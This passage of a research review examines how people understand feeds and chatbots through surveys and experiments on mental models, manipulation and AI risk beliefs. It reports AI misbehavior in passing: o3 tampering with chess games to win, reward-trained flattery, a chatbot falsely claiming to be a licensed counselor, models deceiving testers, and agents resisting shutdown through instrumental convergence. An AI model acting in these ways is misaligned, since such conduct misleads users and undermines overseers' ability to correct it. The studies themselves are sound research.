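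Companies also keep changing their algorithms, usually without saying so. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, describes an imaginary user who hasn't come out to her intolerant family. She believes that Facebook shows posts to people who like similar things, so she tags her posts about queer life in ways that should keep them away from her relatives. This works for a month and then stops when Facebook changes something, so her theory may have been right when she formed it.

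DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people for seven weeks to see how users cope with change. How they adapted depended on how complex their theorizing was and on their overall relationship with the service, including what DeVito calls its "perceived platform spirit" (roughly, what they took the service to stand for). DeVito counted any difference that users perceived as a change, whether or not the company had changed anything. This makes sense in a study of behavior, but a study of judgment would need to separate real changes from imagined ones.

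In 2017 DeVito and two colleagues published a study of #RIPTwitter, the hashtag people used to object to algorithmic ranking on Twitter. Looking back at that work, DeVito says that people often treat a change in an algorithm as something the company has done to them, and that they will start a protest based on what they believe, whether or not it is true. The 2017 study also suggested that earlier researchers had underestimated how many people knew about algorithms because they had overlooked vague understandings, such as knowing that "Twitter decides what I see" without being able to say anything about how.

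Instagram users also protested when the platform introduced algorithmic ranking. Skrubbeltrang, Grunnet and Tarp (2017), in *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, found that users' main themes included commercial interests and the complaint that the new feed would glorify the mainstream. Such a complaint can be reasonable even if the person making it has no idea how the ranking works, because knowing what a company wants is rough evidence of what its product will do.

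### Where people think a chatbot sends their data

Chatbots began to raise similar questions once companies connected them to other services. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people in the United States go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots, using made-up personal details. Google's Gemini searched Google's own hotel service, while OpenAI's ChatGPT searched Expedia, a separate travel company. The participants then drew where they thought their information had gone, and the researchers sorted the drawings into four mental models.

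| Model | Role of the chatbot | Path of the data | People, for Gemini | People, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Does most of the work itself | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | A window onto the parent company | User, chatbot, parent company, hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The same thing as the parent company | User, parent company, sometimes hotel service | 4 | 0 |
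| Agent | Passes requests to the hotel service | User, chatbot, hotel service | 9 | 21 |

People's trust in Gemini depended partly on how they pictured its relationship to Google. Those who saw the two as one thing trusted Gemini as much as they trusted Google. One of them refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was happy to give them because Google was familiar. Those who saw Gemini as a key player didn't extend their trust in Google to Gemini.

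Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo in ChatGPT's replies helps explain the difference. Participants noticed the logo, recognized the company, and concluded that their data went there. The logo correctly showed that Expedia was involved, but it seems to have drawn attention away from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't appear anywhere in the agent model, although everything people type into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI first.

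Some of the difference may have been reasonable. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's website to finish the booking, whereas Gemini appeared to complete it within the chat, and six participants thought ChatGPT had not asked for anything sensitive. Google's reputation also differs from OpenAI's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the logo. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate, but they didn't score the individual drawings, so readers can't check whether people with better drawings had more sensible worries.

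### An error or an act

These drawings are about what companies do with data. How users explain a model's strange behavior matters more for claims that a model has goals or deceives people. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and experience "nonsensical hallucinations", which are meaningless replies to ordinary requests. Participants with a background in computer science or long experience with LLMs saw these replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting of its own accord.

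After the nonsensical reply, the novices, who had found ChatGPT polite and soothing, saw it as an alien or as a humanlike being that might be hostile to humanity. Rapp and colleagues think the experience may have brought out an underlying fear of AI. But a nonsensical reply is very weak evidence that ChatGPT is hostile. A program that picks tokens partly at random will sometimes go off track, and a hostile being would presumably have little reason to produce gibberish.

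The experienced group included people who had studied computing and people who had simply used LLMs a lot, and both tended to see an error. This suggests that people may be able to learn to judge this kind of behavior from what a system does, without learning how it works. However, the study had only 20 participants and no random assignment, and people who are comfortable with technology may be both more likely to use chatbots and less likely to find them eerie.

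Seeing strange behavior as an error can also mislead. "Error" describes gibberish well, but not an agent that rewrites the chessboard in most of its games, because that behavior is regular and gets the agent closer to winning. A person who calls everything unexpected a glitch would dismiss both. The useful question is whether the behavior recurs under the same conditions, but the study's participants were reacting to replies that surprised them.

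### "Just predicting text"

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues studied chatbot behavior that steers people without looking strange. They showed 34 LLM users, all aged 18 to 29, eleven pairs of replies to the same request. Only one reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern, which was based on a real incident. The researchers first asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

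Participants were good at spotting blatant cases. Thirty-one of the 34 objected when the chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about bedroom lighting. But only 17 saw a problem with excessive flattery, and 19 with a needlessly long answer to a simple coding question. Many thought chatbots normally behaved this way. One participant found it heartwarming when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, then felt deceived when she read the more careful reply. Comparing the two replies helped her, as FeedVis had helped the Facebook users.

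These rates count only how often people objected to the manipulative reply, so they are little evidence of how well people can tell manipulative replies from acceptable ones. People also had the better reply in front of them and a researcher asking about manipulation, which they wouldn't have at home. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had no clear relationship to how many patterns they recognized, although self-ratings from 34 people are a weak test of whether knowledge helps.

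Shi and colleagues also report that some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was merely predicting text. Some mixed the two views, saying that the model had no inner life but describing its replies as caring or disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who see an intention may lower their guard, as they would with a friendly person, whereas people who deny one may resist influence but miss subtle steering. This is a plausible guess, but they did not compare recognition rates between the groups.

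Human raters tend to reward replies that seem helpful and agreeable, so fine-tuning can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wanted one. Someone who reasons that a text predictor can't want anything, and therefore can't be steering them, is wrong even though the premise is defensible. People who think the chatbot "wants to be liked" may misunderstand the mechanism and still correctly expect flattery. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, their belief works well for everyday use. But it could mislead them about what would happen if the developers changed the reward, because a person's wish to be liked isn't so easy to remove.

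Participants also disagreed about whom to blame, and their answers depended on the case. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it gave a list of academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People seem to attribute a false identity to a human decision and a false fact to a fault in the machine. But the same training can produce both, and a company can knowingly release a model that makes up references.

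### When the system talks about itself

People reason about chatbots, as they do about feeds, from the outputs they happen to have seen, what other people do, and the company's motives. One of Shi and colleagues' participants was suspicious of the list of references because ChatGPT had previously given her links that didn't match their descriptions. A participant in the hotel study said he would give a chatbot his financial details if he knew that masses of people were doing it. Another hotel participant assumed that Google would use her data to sell her things, reasoning that nobody offers anything for free.

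Suspicion about companies' motives is often justified, and it helps people judge claims about advertising and data. It helps much less with claims about scheming. If a company reports that its model deceived testers, a cynic can say it is advertising the model's power, and if it reports that the model behaved well, the cynic can say it is hiding a problem. The profit motive fits both reports equally well, so people have to look at the test to judge which is true.

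People commonly misattribute the behavior of feeds and chatbots, but in opposite directions. Facebook users who didn't know about the algorithm attributed its choices to other people, while the novices who used a nonsensical ChatGPT attributed a will to the machine. People know that a chatbot is a machine, so they don't attribute its replies to other people. But it writes in the first person, unlike a feed, which makes a mind the most obvious explanation.

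Users can test a chatbot more easily than a feed. The exchange student could not rerun Instagram with all her friends moved to another country, but a chatbot user can ask the same question five times in new conversations, or change one detail and ask again. This takes a few minutes and would show whether an alarming answer was a fluke or a response to the wording of the question.

People can also ask a chatbot to explain itself, but the explanation is much less reliable than it feels. It is more output from the same model, which may have no accurate record of why it produced the earlier answer. Still, what a chatbot says about its own conduct appears to matter to people. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. Apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of whether a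 student came back the next week, stronger than any kind of completed task. Replies in which ChatGPT stated its limits and declined to try were associated with less use.

This is a correlation in a small group, and it concerns use rather than belief. Still, it is a little worrying. An apology may help within the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the same mistake can come back the next day. A frank statement of what the system can't do may be more useful for judging it, but the students seem to have liked that less.

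People don't believe everything a chatbot says about itself. When the chatbot in Shi and colleagues' study claimed to be a licensed counselor and gave a license number, 29 of the 34 participants found the reply manipulative. They could reject the claim because they already knew that a chatbot isn't a real counselor. It is harder to judge a chatbot's claim that it is afraid of being switched off, or that it would never deceive anyone. Most users know nothing that would confirm or refute such a claim, and asking the chatbot whether it is sincere only produces another claim of the same kind.

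## Surveys of what people believe about AI and how knowledge relates to concern

Interviews with a few dozen people can reveal ideas that researchers wouldn't have thought to ask about, but they can't show how common those ideas are. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults a multiple-choice question about what an AI chatbot is doing when it answers a prompt. The institute focused its published analysis on attitudes toward AI but also released the full dataset. Mishra (2026) used that dataset in *How do people think AI works?* to count how many people chose each answer.

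### The database, the script and the guess

| What the chatbot is doing | Share | What is true in it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many products search the web and add the results to the model's text |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% | The model does this at every step |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | A filter can replace a reply with a stock message |
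| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% | Human raters help to train the model beforehand |

Mishra counts only next-word prediction as correct, so 72% of the public got the question wrong. The 28% who got it right is hardly more than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, given the survey's 3.2-point margin of error. People weren't guessing at random, though, since almost half chose the database. Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% the database. Using a chatbot seems to teach people little about how it produces its replies, just as Facebook users in Illinois could look at their feed every day without noticing the filter.

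People did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write. Here 39% correctly said that the systems "read huge amounts of text", while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to answer correctly.

Multiple-choice answers can make people's beliefs about how AI works look more definite than they are. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people in the United States and India find information, reports that interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and fell back on words like "thinking" and "reading". The correct option in Searchlight's question about training also uses "read". Someone who ticks "database" may firmly believe that the answers are stored, or may have chosen it only because it sounded the most computer-like.

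Next-word prediction is the best of the four answers, but it omits details that matter for claims about risk. It is equally true of every LLM, so it can't explain why o3 tampered with its chess games much more often than DeepSeek R1. The survey's answer doesn't mention fine-tuning, rewards or the deployed system. Someone who knows that ChatGPT often searches the web could reasonably choose the database answer and be marked wrong. Someone else could choose the right answer, conclude that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", as Lin warns, and dismiss every report about agents.

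Asking how a chatbot would behave would better identify people who really believe that chatbots look up exact answers. For example, a survey could ask whether a chatbot with no web access might cite an article that doesn't exist. People who hold that belief should say no, however they would describe the process.

### Does the database picture make people trust chatbots?

Mishra suspects that how people think chatbots work affects their attitudes, because people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts have less reason to doubt what it says. This is plausible, but Mishra did not compare the attitudes of people who gave different answers.

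*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025, gives some reason for doubt. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up. If this sample is comparable to the one in which 45% pictured a database, at least 19% of people must hold both that picture and the belief that a definitive answer might be wrong. That is at least two-fifths of the people who picture a database. The two beliefs are compatible, since databases contain mistakes too. But a person who pictures a database might expect the same mistake every time, or expect the company to fix it by correcting one entry.

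People also seem to know more about what chatbots do than about what experts call it. Mishra found that only 51% of the public understood that generative AI makes things up, but the question used the term "hallucination", which 21% took to mean that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% took to mean that too many questions had overwhelmed it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, yet 53% said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. A quiz that relies on jargon will underestimate what people have learned from experience about what AI does.

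### Obedient tools and machines with goals of their own

In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement is hard to mark right or wrong. A chatbot usually waits for a prompt, and an agent starts on a task because someone gave it one. But an agent can take steps nobody mentioned, and training can leave a model with habits nobody wanted. Two people could sensibly give different answers if one is thinking about who starts the work and the other about how it gets done.

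About 65% also agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. That figure and the 41.5% who think the systems only follow orders add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must hold both views. Perhaps they read "systems" to include the companies behind them.

*The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American LLM users by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Forty percent thought it likely that within a decade LLMs would develop their own identity and goals, while 55% thought it likely that humans would control LLMs and that the models would respond to human needs. The margin of error is about five percentage points. The two expectations are compatible, since a system could have its own goals and still be under human control. The first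 question also combines identity with goals, and a chatbot with a steady, recognizable personality might count as having an identity even if it never pursued anything against instructions.

Among the users, 57% said the LLM they used most seemed confident, 40% said it acted at least sometimes as if it understood them, and 7% said it seemed to respond jealously. These answers describe how a chatbot comes across, and someone can say that a chatbot sounds jealous without believing that it feels anything.

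When Americans think of AI, more of them think first of chatbots than of science fiction. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, that asked which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. A first association is only a hint about a mental model, because a person who thinks of ChatGPT first may still expect it to behave like a film villain. In the same survey, 48% said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The Searchlight results suggest that people who have heard a lot about AI may still picture it as a database.

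Metaphors are more informative because people have to explain them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans, in 12 different months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". Software grouped the 11,790 valid answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a library, a friend, a brain, a god and a thief. They used language models to score how human and how warm each metaphor made AI sound. Over the period, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%.

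The metaphors and scores together explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who chose a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who chose a thief trusted it less. The researchers asked how AI works, but they told participants that accuracy wasn't the point, and "thief" sounds more like an accusation than a description of a mechanism. The results therefore connect one attitude with another. The study didn't test whether people who think of AI as a library judge a report about deception better than people who think of it as a friend.

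People are also often both hopeful and worried about AI. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks. At least 47% felt both, so dividing the public into optimists and pessimists would misdescribe about half of it. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate about subjects such as health, elections and legal matters. The sample was probably more familiar with AI than the country as a whole, since almost 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

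### Do people who know more worry more?

Two large studies reach opposite conclusions about how knowledge of AI relates to concern about it. The first is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The pollsters asked people whether AI could already do each of a list of things, such as translating correctly or experiencing genuine emotions, and scored their answers out of 16. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

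High scorers saw more danger in AI. Among them, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers, and 77% said the same about AI becoming impossible to control, compared with 52%. But the score partly measures concern itself. The abilities that the pollsters counted as existing included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had read and believed alarming reports about AI would gain points on these items and would naturally be more worried.

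High scorers also responded more favorably to some of the benefits. Of these respondents, 91% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers may therefore have agreed with fewer statements of any kind, because they were unsure or were hurrying through the questions. That would produce a gap in concern even if knowledge and concern were unrelated.

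The poll is most useful for comparing tested knowledge with self-rated knowledge. Among people who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert, 36% thought something would prevent the development of superhuman AI, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers on the knowledge test. Self-described experts were also among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. Some may have overrated their knowledge, and others may work in the industry and have their own reasons to favor unrestricted development. Either way, researchers who only asked people how much they know could easily have concluded that knowledge makes people less cautious.

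*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its seven studies tested people's AI literacy, in most cases with multiple-choice quizzes of 17 or 25 questions about concepts, uses, good practice and regulation. They focused on receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI. People with lower scores were usually more receptive. Undergraduates who scored lower, for instance, were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments. When the researchers asked people to guess the result, about two-thirds or more in each of four groups expected better-informed people to be more receptive.

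Tully and colleagues explain this by suggesting that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. Someone who doesn't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may assume it has a sense of humor and be amazed, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In line with this, people with lower literacy scores agreed more often that AI seems magical, and these impressions statistically accounted for part of the link between literacy and receptivity.

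In the fifth study, the low scorers who were more receptive to AI were also more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete, and they thought it less capable. So receptivity is a poor guide to how dangerous people think AI is. The difference in fear was small. Two or three more correct answers out of 17 were associated with about a fifth of a point less fear on a seven-point scale.

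The seventh study comes closest to testing judgment. One group rated whether they would prefer a human or an AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other group rated tasks that seem not to, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People with higher literacy were less keen on AI than others for the first kind of task and keener on it for the second. They seem to have distinguished between the two kinds more sharply than others did. But the researchers didn't check whether AI did the tasks well, and the distinction may be wrong. Language models sometimes invent sources, so checking sources isn't obviously a safer job for an AI than writing an editorial.

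The two findings on fear can both be true. Bryson Gillette tested what people think AI can do and asked about future systems far more capable than today's. Tully and colleagues tested knowledge of a broader mix of facts and asked about more general fears, such as losing our humanity. Formal education made almost no difference in the survey by Eom and colleagues, where 48% of both college graduates and people with no more than a high school education considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The relationship between knowledge and concern apparently depends on the kind of knowledge.

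### What a correlation leaves open

If people who score well on an AI literacy quiz are less afraid of AI, learning about it may have calmed them. But people who find AI frightening may also avoid reading about it, or both knowledge and fear could depend on something else, such as general education. In the third study by Tully and colleagues, scores on the AI quiz correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. The researchers adjusted for this and still found that people with low AI quiz scores used AI more, but the study measured use, not fear. The adjustment also couldn't account for influences that weren't measured.

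They acknowledge that they measured literacy without trying to change it, because meaningfully raising it takes time and motivation. To find out what effect knowledge has, researchers have to teach a randomly chosen group of people and not others, as trials of AI lessons do.

These surveys mostly compared people's knowledge with how worried, trusting or keen they were about AI, not with how well they could tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Even proof that knowledge reduces fear would therefore not show that it improves judgment.

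### Experts who know the mechanism and disagree

People who understand machine learning still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. Still, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", a statement that the safety researchers in the sample overwhelmingly rejected. 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

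Field sorts experts' opinions into two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs within each tend to go together. For example, experts who see AI as a tool are more likely to say that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. But these correlations don't prove that there are two separate camps, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the extremes. The experts also had some common ground, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

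Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system designed to find new drugs and a system designed to make money on the stock market would both do worse if somebody switched them off, and could both benefit from more computers. If the idea is right, an AI might resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to want to survive and it has no fear of death.

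Experts who knew the term were a little less likely to think that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for a related term, "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew that term, 15% believed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

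Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. That could be part of the explanation, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship program on AI safety. Because they were both familiar with the terms and very concerned, they raised the correlation between familiarity and concern in the whole sample. Knowing a field's vocabulary also tends to go with believing its claims, whether or not they are true. For example, people who know astrological terms are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology. The most concerned experts, meanwhile, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

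Each expert also read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions changed too little to distinguish from chance. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how common each view is among experts in general, but they show that people can understand how models work and still disagree about whether anyone could control a much more advanced one.

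### Eight weeks of argument

A short text may be too little to change an expert's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something much more intensive, bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would never recover.

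Over eight weeks, the concerned participants and the skeptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate of AI risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

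Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. The institute gives the example of a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, because nobody can expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI systems before 2030. On average, the groups expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points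 to about 21.5.

Most of the disagreement seems to have come from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both starting points are reasonable, and more facts about transformers or training data wouldn't show which fits AI better.

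The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often informed people disagree. But the groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150 after hours of study, so at least one group must have been far off. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who learns enough will arrive at the right amount of concern.

The two groups disagreed less on other questions. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some skeptics also considered their own estimates for 2100 alarming, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe but much less about how to respond to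 it.

The forecasts record what these people thought a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. Most of the shorter-term questions will have answers in 2030, which will show which group predicted the near future better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in the same group's estimate for 2100.

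## Experiments on whether people can predict what a system will do

Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, but researchers can check a prediction about a system's next move within seconds.

### Predicting a feed without knowing how it works

Popowski and colleagues showed each of 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants knew that the algorithm might use the text or the displayed figures, such as likes and posting times, but not how it worked. They studied the feed for at least a minute, then looked at pairs of new posts and said which one the algorithm would rank higher. They answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth.

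Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three criteria. It had to be available, meaning that its concept comes to mind easily when people look at the feed. It had to be compact, so that people can treat it as a single idea. And it had to be aligned, meaning that the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. (In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to human values and goals instead.)

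An algorithm that put the most toxic posts first met all three criteria, even though it relied on a deep learning model whose calculations nobody could follow. People notice abuse in political posts, think of it as one thing, and their judgments about which posts contain it mostly match the model's output. Another algorithm ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. That rule is far simpler, but it isn't available, because hardly anyone thinks of commas when looking at a feed.

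One algorithm that failed on compactness ranked posts by writing quality, but reversed the order depending on whether a post had more likes than the median. Writing quality and likes are both familiar concepts, but this rule doesn't combine them into a single idea. To make an algorithm that failed on alignment, the researchers ranked posts by likes and then swapped some of them at random, so someone who correctly guessed "likes" would still often get the answer wrong.

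People predicted 85% of the rankings correctly when an algorithm met all three criteria and 54% when it failed at least one. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each algorithm that met all three criteria and at most 61.6% for each of the others.

So people can predict a system that follows a concept they already have, even if it is very complex and they don't know how it works. They can fail to predict a trivially simple system that follows no such concept. Telling participants about the commas would presumably have helped a great deal, which suggests that facts about how a system works are most useful when its behavior matches nothing people would think of themselves. Such a fact can fit in one sentence for a feed, but nobody can write that sentence for an LLM.

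The alignment criterion makes this result less surprising, because the predictions of someone who has found the right concept and applies it just as the algorithm does can hardly be wrong. It is more informative that people rarely found the right concept. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described a rule that closely matched the real one, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three criteria. When the algorithm had nothing to do with likes, replies or views, 44% of participants still thought it did.

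Many people did well with the wrong theory. Posts with many likes also had many replies, so someone who thought the feed ranked posts by replies would have answered every question about the likes algorithm correctly. One participant put the shorter post on top and scored 87%, although the real rule combined likes, retweets and views. In an earlier version of the experiment, people did unexpectedly well on an algorithm that divided likes by views. Popowski and colleagues found that many had used unrelated theories that happened to give the right answers. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which those theories gave wrong answers.

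They left that algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because it was a borderline case of compactness. The gap between 85% and 54% therefore comes from clear cases, and many real systems probably fall between them.

### A helpful person, with exceptions

People who use a chatbot every day can easily come to think of it as behaving like a helpful person. This picture seems to meet all three criteria: it is familiar, it is a single idea, and the chatbot's replies mostly fit it in ordinary use. But claims about AI risk are largely about cases where the replies don't fit it.

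Suppose a chatbot behaves like a helpful person in 99 conversations out of 100 and quite differently in the other one. Someone who always predicts helpfulness will be right 99% of the time, which would have been an excellent score in the feed experiment, but they will be wrong about every exception, which is when the prediction matters. Ten practice conversations would usually not reveal the problem, because all ten would be ordinary about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90).

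The feed experiment didn't test this. Even the algorithm that reversed its ranking did so for about half of the posts, so participants were bound to see it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that to detect an algorithm's errors, people often need to know what it does internally. They add that a rough picture may be enough for someone browsing for entertainment, but not for someone who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. That person needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate.

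People can predict rare behavior more easily if they know what triggers it, as hopeless games did in the chess experiment. But they can't learn about a trigger from ordinary use if it never occurs there, so someone has to look for it and publish the result.

People seem to assume that a model will act like a person even when they have seen none of its choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine small decisions about money, such as how much to bet or give away. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a busy user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

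In one of the problems, participants could give away any part of 100 tokens, and the recipient would get double. They gave 29 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 33, but it gave 64 of the user's tokens. In a game where two players could cooperate or betray each other, 57% of participants cooperated. On average, they predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. GPT-4o was more generous than people in the first problem and much less cooperative in the second, so assuming that it is generally kinder or generally colder than people would have led to a wrong prediction in one of them.

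He and colleagues scored the average prediction by where it fell between people's average choice and GPT-4o's, from 0 if it matched the people to 1 if it matched the model. In the doubling problem, the prediction was about 4 tokens from the people's average and 31 from the model's, so it scored 4 divided by 35, or roughly 0.1. Scores across all nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

Participants also expected the chatbot to resemble them personally. In the doubling problem, someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about five more. People who used AI more often didn't make better predictions. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted what human participants would choose and were much more accurate, although they relied on their own preferences about as heavily.

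GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had it answer without reasoning first. Newer models might make choices closer to what people expect. People's tendency to project their own preferences onto a model is likely to remain a source of error for longer, because people with opposing preferences can't all be right that the same model shares theirs.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a model can hurt people who overestimate how similar it is to them. Someone might believe a model's bias is half its true size. If the bias is very large, they notice enough of it to make their own decisions. If the developers reduce it a little, it may seem acceptable, so the person hands over decisions they would still have made better alone. The same could happen with safety if a modest improvement persuades people to give an agent much more access.

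### From one answer to the next

Most people judge a chatbot from a few answers and guess how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 types of test task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

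For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed fairly consistent patterns. A small language model trained on the judgments could predict whether a new pair would change people's minds, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones, 46% of the time against 32%. One might judge a person the same way, since someone who fails an easy question probably can't answer a hard one.

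LLMs often broke these patterns. One model, Llama-2 70B, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed in another with nearly the same wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar failure, "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but fails at a task that anyone who understood the definition would find easy.

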